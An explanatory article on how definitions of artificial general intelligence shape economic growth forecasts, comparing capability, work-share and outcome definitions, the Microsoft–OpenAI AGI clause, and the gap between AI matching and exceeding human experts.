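# Artificial general intelligence as a premise in economic forecasts: what "matching or exceeding human reasoning" means and how it changes the result

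## What an AGI premise does in an economic forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Economists often start from the premise that AGI arrives, usually by a stated year, and work out what happens to output, wages and jobs.

Under an AGI premise, a forecast treats AI more like additional workers than like a tool. Software that helps an accountant makes that accountant more productive, but the number of accountants still limits how much accounting gets done. Software that can do everything an accountant does is more like an extra accountant, and firms can add copies as fast as they can buy computers. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives this difference between a tool and an expansion of the labour pool as the reason for drawing the line at the human level.

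RAND, an American research institute, estimated the difference by simulating two stylised worlds, one in which AI only assists people and one in which it can replace workers completely. Annual growth in the second world was higher by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 2.6 at the median, so a minority of very fast runs pulled the average up. RAND treats the result as an upper bound because it assumes that developers make such systems safe and that firms deploy them successfully. Even so, 3.8 points is less than half the increase needed to raise an economy's growth from 2% to 10%.

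### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing would destabilise relations between the great powers. He also expected wage labour and global markets to stop organising the world economy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces his definition in its briefing *AGI*. The definition covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and it adds an economic test that people can use them in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

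The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he emailed friends for ideas and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He has never been fully happy with the word "general", because every real system is better at some problems than others.

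Most people now encounter the term AGI through a short definition. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer by Bergmann and Downie (2024), defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". METR's definition covers the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use "virtually all domains" in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of economists' conference papers. Journalists and forecasters shorten this further, to AI that "matches or exceeds human reasoning". The shorter version leaves out much that employers pay for, such as remembering a client's history or handling a difficult meeting.

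### The four parts of an AGI forecast

The sentence "AGI by 2030 will raise growth to 10% a year" combines a capability, a date, an assumption about adoption and an economic effect. Any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.

To understand what capability a forecast assumes, a reader needs to know which tasks the AI must do, which people it must match, and whether it must do the work at a competitive price. Economists' assumptions differ widely. Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI directly affects only management, professional, sales and office work, and not the work of builders and electricians. One definition in METR's collection equates AGI with 10% growth in world output. A forecast that uses this definition can predict only when AGI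 will arrive, because the 10% growth is already part of the definition.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI or offered a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. A forecaster who takes their word for it treats the capability and its date as settled, so the 10% depends entirely on adoption and economic effect.

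The date in an AGI forecast may refer to the first working system in a laboratory, to a product that any firm can buy, or to the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A small change in the date can greatly change the economic result. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, output in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI, and almost all of that gap opens after 2027. If the same path were delayed by two or three years, little of the gap would be left by 2030. Agrawal and colleagues set the date aside and asked their contributors to assume that the technology exists. The resulting papers are about what would follow from AGI, so they are not evidence that it is coming by 2030.

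Adoption is the step between AI being able to do the work and firms using it. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, says electricity took 40 years to spread and computers took 20. AI might spread faster, he argues, because it can do some of the compliance and regulatory paperwork that slows its own introduction. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) considers delays within organisations. In a summary of that essay, Imas argues that measuring a single AI agent is a mistake, because firms are transformed when agents can work together, which most benchmarks do not measure. Forecasters also count from different starting points. Goldman Sachs projected a ten-year boost to productivity, but according to Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI.

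The predicted effect can also be ambiguous. "Growth of 10%" could refer to one country or the world, total output or output per worker, a single year or decades. Growth rising to 10% is different from growth rising by 10 percentage points.

The whole forecast is right only if every part of it is right, so confidence in it should be lower than confidence in any one part. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, fast adoption a 50% chance if AGI arrives, and 10% growth a 40% chance if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

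### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change after inflation. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of GDP growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose GDP grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and workers receive 60% of national income while owners of capital receive 40%. Labour then accounts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points of GDP growth and capital for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth.

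A forecast of total factor productivity (TFP) is usually lower than a forecast of labour productivity, or output per worker, for the same technology, because firms respond to higher productivity by investing more. OECD economists forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. When one forecaster reports TFP and another reports labour productivity, part of the difference between their figures comes from the choice of measure.

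In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. If output without AI is 100, workers receive 60 and capital owners 40. With AI, output is 132, of which workers receive 59.4 and capital owners 72.6. Total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI, but pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5% below its path without AI, and pay in all other occupations ends up 34% above.

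The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs that buyers use changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks. If the tasks that AI performs then become half as expensive relative to other tasks, buyers use about 41% more of them relative to the others, and relative spending on them falls to 71% of what it was. At an elasticity of 2, buyers would use four times as much and relative spending would double. So when the elasticity is below 1 and AI makes some tasks cheaper, a larger share of total spending goes to the other tasks. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, so a forecaster can find support for either result.

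A forecast also depends on whether AI raises the level of output once or raises its growth rate permanently. A 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, includes both effects. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a one-off gain of 18% over ten years. They then add one percentage point to annual growth, because the same workers also innovate faster. Without AI, productivity rises by 33% in 20 years. The one-off gain raises that to about 57%, and adding the extra point of growth raises it to about 91%. After 40 years, the one-off gain still adds 18%, while the extra point of growth has compounded to 48%.

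Past technologies mostly gave a one-off gain. Electricity and computers made countries permanently richer, as Shenk notes, but growth then settled back towards its trend. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on AI doing the research that produces new ideas, and even that may not be enough. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate. By 2030, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three of their scenarios. They think this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

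Growth rates are easier to judge as doubling times. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage is accurate at 2% but becomes inaccurate at rates as high as 30%.

| Growth a year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 4% | 18 | 148 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
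| 15% | 5 | 405 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

World output grew by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 and by 2.8% a year in the 20th century, according to the briefing *Eureka all day long*. At the second rate, output doubles every 25 years. People who expect AGI to bring growth of 20 to 30% a year cite past accelerations as precedent, but those took generations, and the one in the sample sentence would have to happen within a few years.

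### The spread of published forecasts

Cunningham's compendium covers fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025, and five of them show the range. The low forecasts come from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the effects of economic policy. Goldman Sachs's forecast is in the middle. The high forecasts come from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who modelled a transition to AGI, and the research group Epoch AI, whose GATE model links spending on computing power to automation and growth.

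| Forecast | Result | What it measures | AI it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | At most 0.71% over ten years | TFP | Little further progress; AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% higher by 2035 | Productivity and GDP | Generative AI, with savings per task growing slowly; no new products |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Just under 1.5 points a year for ten years | US labour productivity | Generative AI on tasks up to level 4 of 7 in difficulty; no robots |
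| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% a year | GDP | AGI, with every task automated within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30% a year by 2035 | World output | Automation that spreads towards all tasks as computing power grows |

Twelve of the fourteen forecasts put the gain below three percentage points a year. The other two, at 18% and 30%, are the only ones that model the automation of all work. The 10% in the sample sentence falls between these two groups, where there are no forecasts. Neither high figure is a straightforward prediction. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from one of three scenarios, and Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, has written that he does not expect 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

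Acemoglu's calculation shows how much the assumptions have to change between the two groups. He takes 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and puts the saving at 27% of labour costs. Since labour is a little under 60% of all costs, TFP rises by 0.71%. If AI could do every task and firms automated all of them, the same formula would give a gain of about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. An AGI premise alone therefore does not produce 10% growth. The forecaster must also assume much larger savings per task, or switch to a model in which AI adds to the workforce and some of the extra output pays for more AI. Switching is reasonable, because Acemoglu's formula is an approximation that suits small changes, but much of the extra growth then comes from the choice of model, so it helps to check which model a forecast uses.

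Some of the numbers also measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Cunningham lists all fourteen as "excess" annual growth, but the 18% and 30% are total growth rates, which include ordinary growth. Shenk describes the difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% as 25-fold, but the 0.71% is a ten-year total and the 18% is for a single year. On an annual basis, Korinek's figure is more than 200 times Acemoglu's.

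Some of these fourteen estimates share inputs or methods. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements took a boost of 1.5 points a year as an input, partly from Goldman Sachs, and calculated its effect on output. A study of Europe by economists at the International Monetary Fund reuses Acemoglu's method with almost the same numbers (19.9% exposure, 23% adoption and 27% savings). The low estimates therefore agree partly because they share a formula.

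Korinek and colleagues have since modelled three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above its path without AI. They match the first to estimates like Acemoglu's, the second to those of the banks and consultancies, and the third to the literature on AGI. In the third, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 although AI does slightly less than half of today's cognitive work, which is well short of AGI. Double-digit growth in this model therefore does not require AGI, provided that adoption is fast and the gains per task are large.

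Economic forecasts that assume little further AI progress have so far underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. His comparison covers what AI can do, not its effect on economic output. Imas, writing in the same month, found the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged", so an economist who underestimated AI in 2024 may still have been roughly right about GDP so far.

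## Identify the definition the forecast relies on

In a 2025 speech on the EU budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" but that the Commission now expected this "already next year". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark to show how far the idea of AGI has entered politics. An economist could not calculate anything from the remark, because "approach" sets no threshold and "human reasoning" doesn't specify which people or tasks.

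The definition behind a forecast is often in a footnote, a glossary or the wording of a survey question. If a forecaster takes the AGI date from another source, the date depends on that source's definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The definitions of AGI that matter most for economics fall into three families, based on mental abilities, how much work AI can do, or an economic result.

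Agreeing on a definition would remove the disputes that are only about words, but it would not settle every dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

### Definitions that test mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with a score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Ten abilities are worth 10 percentage points each, and a total score of 100% counts as AGI.

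Each ability breaks down into narrower ones. General knowledge consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each worth 2 points. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. The framework specifies what to test but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models this way.

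| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

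Both models are older than the leading systems of 2026, so these totals illustrate the method and do not measure current AI.

Because the ten abilities count equally, a model can have a high total score and still have a serious gap. A model with full marks in nine abilities and zero in storing long-term memories would score 90%, but it could not get to know a client's business over a year, which is much of what a firm pays an experienced accountant for. If a job needs all ten abilities, the lowest score is more useful to a forecaster than the total.

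Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They warn that their score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". One of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, is an economist who studies AI, so the warning deserves some weight from anyone who wants to use the score in a growth model.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems instead of setting one threshold. It rates performance separately from generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. METR summarises its five performance levels as running from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled person. The paper placed ChatGPT and Gemini at "Emerging AGI" because they fell below the median skilled person in most domains. Most earlier ideas of AGI correspond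 to the next level up, "Competent".

A writer can therefore cite Morris and colleagues for the statement that a kind of AGI existed in 2023, so a growth forecast that cites them has to state which level of AGI it uses. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that the scheme does not specify which tasks should count or how to sample them.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, rather than as performance. His ARC-AGI tests give a system unfamiliar puzzles, though ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, says even a perfect score would not prove AGI. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning available between requests. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, so a definition that relies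 on a test score also needs to specify the test conditions.

### Definitions that count work

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In 2019, however, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. Most paid work does not require world-level expertise, so a system could meet the charter's definition long before it met the 2019 description.

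Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe, define AGI as AI systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". The wording resembles the charter's, but this definition requires AI only to match people and excludes physical work. If cognitive work makes up 60% of all work by value, as Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed, AI that could do just over half of it would meet the RAND Europe definition while covering about 30% of all work. To meet the charter's definition without robots, AI would have to cover more than half of all work, which at that share is more than about 83% of cognitive work.

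"Most" also needs a unit. Fletcher and Khan describe a suggestion from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that uses money. In his "Economic Turing Test", an AI agent passes if it performs a job without revealing that it is AI and the employer decides to hire it. Mann sets the threshold for transformative AI at half of all jobs, weighted by money. In an economy with 1 million lawyers earning $100,000 a year and 3 million shop workers earning $30,000, AI that could do only the lawyers' jobs would cover 25% of jobs but 53% of pay, so it would reach the halfway threshold only if jobs were weighted by pay.

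Work-based definitions are also hard to assess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rates OpenAI's definition "Not Assessable" because an evaluator would have to test AI against an ever-growing set of tasks. A forecaster can largely avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks at a date, as Korinek and colleagues do when they refer to today's cognitive work. But a fixed list leaves out new kinds of jobs, which may matter a great deal for wages.

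Some of these definitions are much stricter than others. METR uses the term only for AI that can automate nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complex projects that last months. Sarma and colleagues require only that systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If a forecaster takes a date from one definition and an economic effect from the other, the date may be years too early or too late.

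### Definitions that look for an economic result

METR cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for the definition of AGI as 10% growth in world output. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI by a profit of about $100 billion. Transformative AI, a related term, means AI that changes the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did.

These thresholds are far apart. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so 10% growth adds more than $10 trillion in a year, at least a hundred times the profit in the contract. The industrial revolution threshold is ambiguous. World growth rose from 0.5% to 2.8% a year, and a second change as large could mean adding another 2.3 percentage points, for growth of about 5%, or multiplying by 5.6 again, for about 16%.

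A profit test is also a poor way to distinguish AGI from a successful ordinary product. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for AGI to "generate" the profit, and point out that if profit from ordinary products counts, reaching the threshold is only a matter of time. A company that earned $10 billion a year would reach it in ten years without improving its AI.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

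For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because under a clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The 2019 contract later became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI follows OpenAI's charter almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of a news item from The Verge.

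The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes a 2023 agreement that reportedly kept the definition's wording about valuable work and added maximum returns for early investors of around $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. As Willison quotes the report, the systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits, and two companies could easily disagree about whether a system that has not yet made any money has that ability.

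In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including post-AGI models, through 2032 in either case. Early verification would therefore probably help OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

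OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April no longer ties payments to it. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

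Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September 2026, when reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Siegler thinks the term has become marketing.

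Under the published terms, a declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI now has no effect on payments between the two companies, and the terms don't require an outside panel to check it. A forecaster who dates AGI by company announcements is therefore predicting what companies will announce.

### The term in US law

Congress has written AGI into law without defining it. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, it ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must write policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", analyse the technologies that could lead to them, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The section uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times, but its list of definitions covers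 only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

The gap has had little practical effect so far, because section 1535 only tells the committee to study, plan and report, and no company gains or loses a right when a system becomes AGI. Congress did write a threshold elsewhere in the act where it needed one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note in *The NDAA* (2026) that section 1533 requires assessments of "major" AI systems, limited to those with at least 500 users a year in the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) refers only to advanced AI, not to AGI, in its summary of section 1535.

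The committee might supply a working definition in its report to Congress, due by January 31, 2027. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, and the act gives it no staff or budget of its own. Until the committee reports, a forecaster can't cite section 1535 for a definition of AGI.

### Six questions for any definition

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on unstated choices about the people, the tasks and the conditions. An economic forecast needs to specify these choices and a few more.

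**Which humans?** Fletcher and Khan observe that a company's definition could refer to the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. An AI that outperforms 60% of radiologists beats the median radiologist, but it would not improve quality at a hospital that employs only the top third. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ in the tools they can use, so a person with a spreadsheet is a different benchmark from a person without one. Minimal AGI (about the level of an average person) and superintelligence (far above everyone) are defined against different groups of people.

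A definition should specify whether it covers all, most or some tasks, and whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours they take or what employers pay for them.

**Is physical work included?** Excluding it makes the threshold easier to reach and the economic effect smaller. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing unless the forecaster says otherwise.

Most definitions of AGI do not mention cost. An exception is high-level machine intelligence, the survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Cost affects when firms adopt AI. If a worker costs $50 an hour and AI needs $200 of computing to do the same hour's work, almost no firm will use the AI, even though it can do the job. If the price of that computing halves every year, AI will match the worker's cost after two years.

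The forecast depends partly on how reliable the AI is assumed to be. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If employees have to check everything it produces, the cost of the AI should include their time.

**Does the definition refer to capability or actual use?** Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from deployment in organisations and from the transformation of society. The three can be years apart, and a growth forecast needs a date for deployment.

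The table applies the questions to five definitions. For *Levels of AGI* it uses the "Competent" level.

| Question | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | OpenAI's charter | Negele and colleagues | Nadella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | A well-educated adult | The median skilled person | "Humans" | "Humans" | No comparison with people |
| Which tasks? | Tests of ten mental abilities | A wide range of tasks | Most economically valuable work | Most economically useful cognitive work | None in particular |
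| Physical work? | No | No | Yes, by implication | No | Yes, if it adds to output |
| At what cost? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | Low enough for wide use, by implication |
| How reliably? | Partly: one test covers invented facts | No answer | "Highly autonomous" suggests little supervision | No answer | Well enough for wide use, by implication |
| Capability or use? | Capability | Capability | Capability | Capability | Economic result of use |

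The four capability definitions do not specify what AI work costs, so a forecaster who uses one has to assume a price before calculating an effect on growth. Nadella's definition implies that firms find AI cheap and reliable enough to use widely, but a forecaster cannot work out from it what the AI can do.

### Circular forecasts

A forecast is circular if its definition of AGI already includes its conclusion. Replacing "AGI" with the definition shows whether this is the case. With Nadella's definition, "AGI will bring 10% growth" becomes "10% growth will bring 10% growth". The mistake is harder to see when the definition comes from one document and the forecast from another.

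Another check is to imagine a result that would prove the forecast wrong. Suppose the forecast is that AGI will bring 10% growth, and by 2032 AI can do every office job but the world economy is growing at 4%. The forecast has failed if AGI means AI that can do office jobs. But if AGI is defined as 10% growth, a defender can keep saying that AGI has not arrived for as long as growth stays below 10%.

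If a forecast defines AGI by economic growth, "AGI by 2030" means that world growth will reach 10% by 2030. A survey of AI researchers about what machines will be able to do is poor evidence for this, because growth also depends on investment, regulation and how quickly firms adopt AI.

A forecast can be partly circular. If a forecaster defines AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable work, the conclusion that AI could replace workers only restates the definition. The definition doesn't determine what happens to growth and wages, so those effects still have to be modeled.

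### Switching definitions between the date and the effect

A forecast might say, "AGI is plausible by 2035, and economists have shown that AGI could raise growth to 18%." The date could come from Negele and colleagues, who consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AI that can do most cognitive work. The 18% comes from a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates every task within 20 years. If cognitive work is 60% of all work, the RAND Europe definition requires AI to be capable of a little over 30% of all work, while the growth figure assumes that AI actually does 100%. The forecast gives no reason to expect AI to do the remaining work, roughly 70% of the total, by 2035.

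A reader can find a switch by writing out the definitions behind the date and the effect, then answering the six questions for each. Wherever the answers differ, the forecast needs another assumption. In this example, the forecaster could assume that AI starts at 30% of all work in 2035 and takes on another 5 percentage points each year. It would then reach all work in 2049, 14 years after the date in the forecast. The gap can be much longer. Sarma and colleagues note that in one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two milestones that both sound like AGI were 69 years apart.

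The same mistake occurs in claims that AGI is already here. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the "well-educated adult" standard, but they require all ten abilities, which is a far harder test than "many tasks". The claim held only under definitions that grade performance on tasks. It failed under the ten-ability score and Chollet's definition, and the result was inconclusive under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might change some of these verdicts, but the "many tasks" and ten-ability standards would still differ.

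### The case for outcome definitions

People who prefer outcome definitions can reply that these are at least measurable. Statistical agencies publish GDP every quarter, and auditors check company profits. AGI Society finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, although researchers have proposed many. An outcome definition also makes it harder for a company to declare success based on a benchmark. And it measures what finance ministries care about, since a system that passes every exam but leaves output unchanged does not affect tax revenue.

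This is a good argument for using outcomes to settle a bet, but growth has other causes. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades without AGI, so a national version of Nadella's test would have given a false positive. The test can also give a false negative if AI can do almost all work but laws or slow adoption keep firms from using it. GDP figures arrive late and agencies revise them, so a government that waited for 10% growth would learn about AGI only after the economy had changed. Capability can be measured too. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a numerical score, although people can dispute the choice of tests and weights.

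A growth forecast should use both kinds of definition, one for its premise and the other for its prediction. The premise should be a capability at a stated cost, for example AI that can do 80% of today's office tasks for less than the workers' pay by 2030. The prediction should be GDP growth, which readers can check against the published figures.

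## Separate matching humans from exceeding them

The phrase "matches or exceeds human reasoning" combines two claims with different economic effects. If AI that costs $10 an hour to run matches an accountant who costs $50, a firm gets the same accounts and saves $40 an hour. If AI exceeds every chemist, a drug company may get a molecule that no chemist it could hire would have found. The effect of matching depends mainly on price and on how many copies firms can run, while the effect of exceeding depends on how much better-than-human work is worth. Because the phrase joins the claims with "or", a forecaster can switch from the easier one to the harder one without noticing.

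### The ladder of comparison

"Human" can mean an average person, an expert, the best person in a field or a large organisation of experts. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes systems at both ends of this range. Its AGI performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. At that speed, outperforming 20,000 experts means doing more than 200,000 years of expert work in a year.

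The imagined experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, they could, in principle, build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, so no AI could beat them.

The two ends are far apart, and Todd lists some milestones between them from AI Futures, a forecasting group. One is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is a version of ASI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on some scale and the best person scores 80, this ASI would need to score 140.

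The lowest level is also somewhat unclear. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level in *Levels of AGI*, but that level compares AI with the median skilled person rather than the median person, who cannot prepare a company's accounts. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because firms rarely hire someone at random.

Some standards set both a minimum quality and a maximum cost. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. If an expert costs $100 an hour, an AI that costs $500 for the same work still meets the cost limit. A firm would pay that only if the AI's work were much better or much faster. An AI this expensive could affect wages less than a cheap one that matches the median professional.

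| AI performs as well as, or better than | Who uses the standard | What a firm could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| The median person | Genewein and colleagues, for AGI | Automate desk work that needs little training |
| The median skilled person | *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Add typical professionals by buying computing |
| The top 10% of experts | LEAP panel | Give every client a leading expert |
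| The best person in each field | AI Futures | Expand work that now depends on a few people |
| Tens of thousands of experts together | Genewein and colleagues, for ASI | Solve problems that defeat whole organisations |

### The case that matching people is enough

Training each new accountant takes years, but an AI developer can train a model once and then copy it, including everything it has learned on the job. Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow with computing power. AI can think faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory and share experience between copies. A firm can also start copies when work arrives and stop them when it is done. A million copies of an average worker would therefore differ from a human workforce, since all of them could know within hours what one of them had learned.

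Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even though no single system would be smarter than a person.

The number of copies could rise quickly. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Their product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, developers who could run 1 million AI workers would be able to run 1 billion three years later, if they kept using the same share of their computers for this.

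Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by about three-quarters each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. These figures extend past trends, which may not last. Genewein and colleagues add that the most useful models might need much more computing than today's, or that developers might use the extra capacity for research.

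AI is also unlikely to match people without exceeding them somewhere. Current models are already far better than people at some tasks, so by the time AI matches people at the tasks it does worst, it will be well above them at the tasks it does best. The case where AI only matches people is therefore somewhat artificial, but it's still useful to know whether a forecast requires AI to match people or to exceed them.

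### The case that AI has to exceed people

Adding more workers barely helps with some problems. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to include each of many components. Every additional component doubles the number of possible designs, so a firm with a thousand times as many workers checking designs can handle only ten more components, and one with a million times as many can handle only 20 more. A person with a good idea of where to look could do better than all of them. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that brute-force computer search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that the large gains have come from searching more efficiently.

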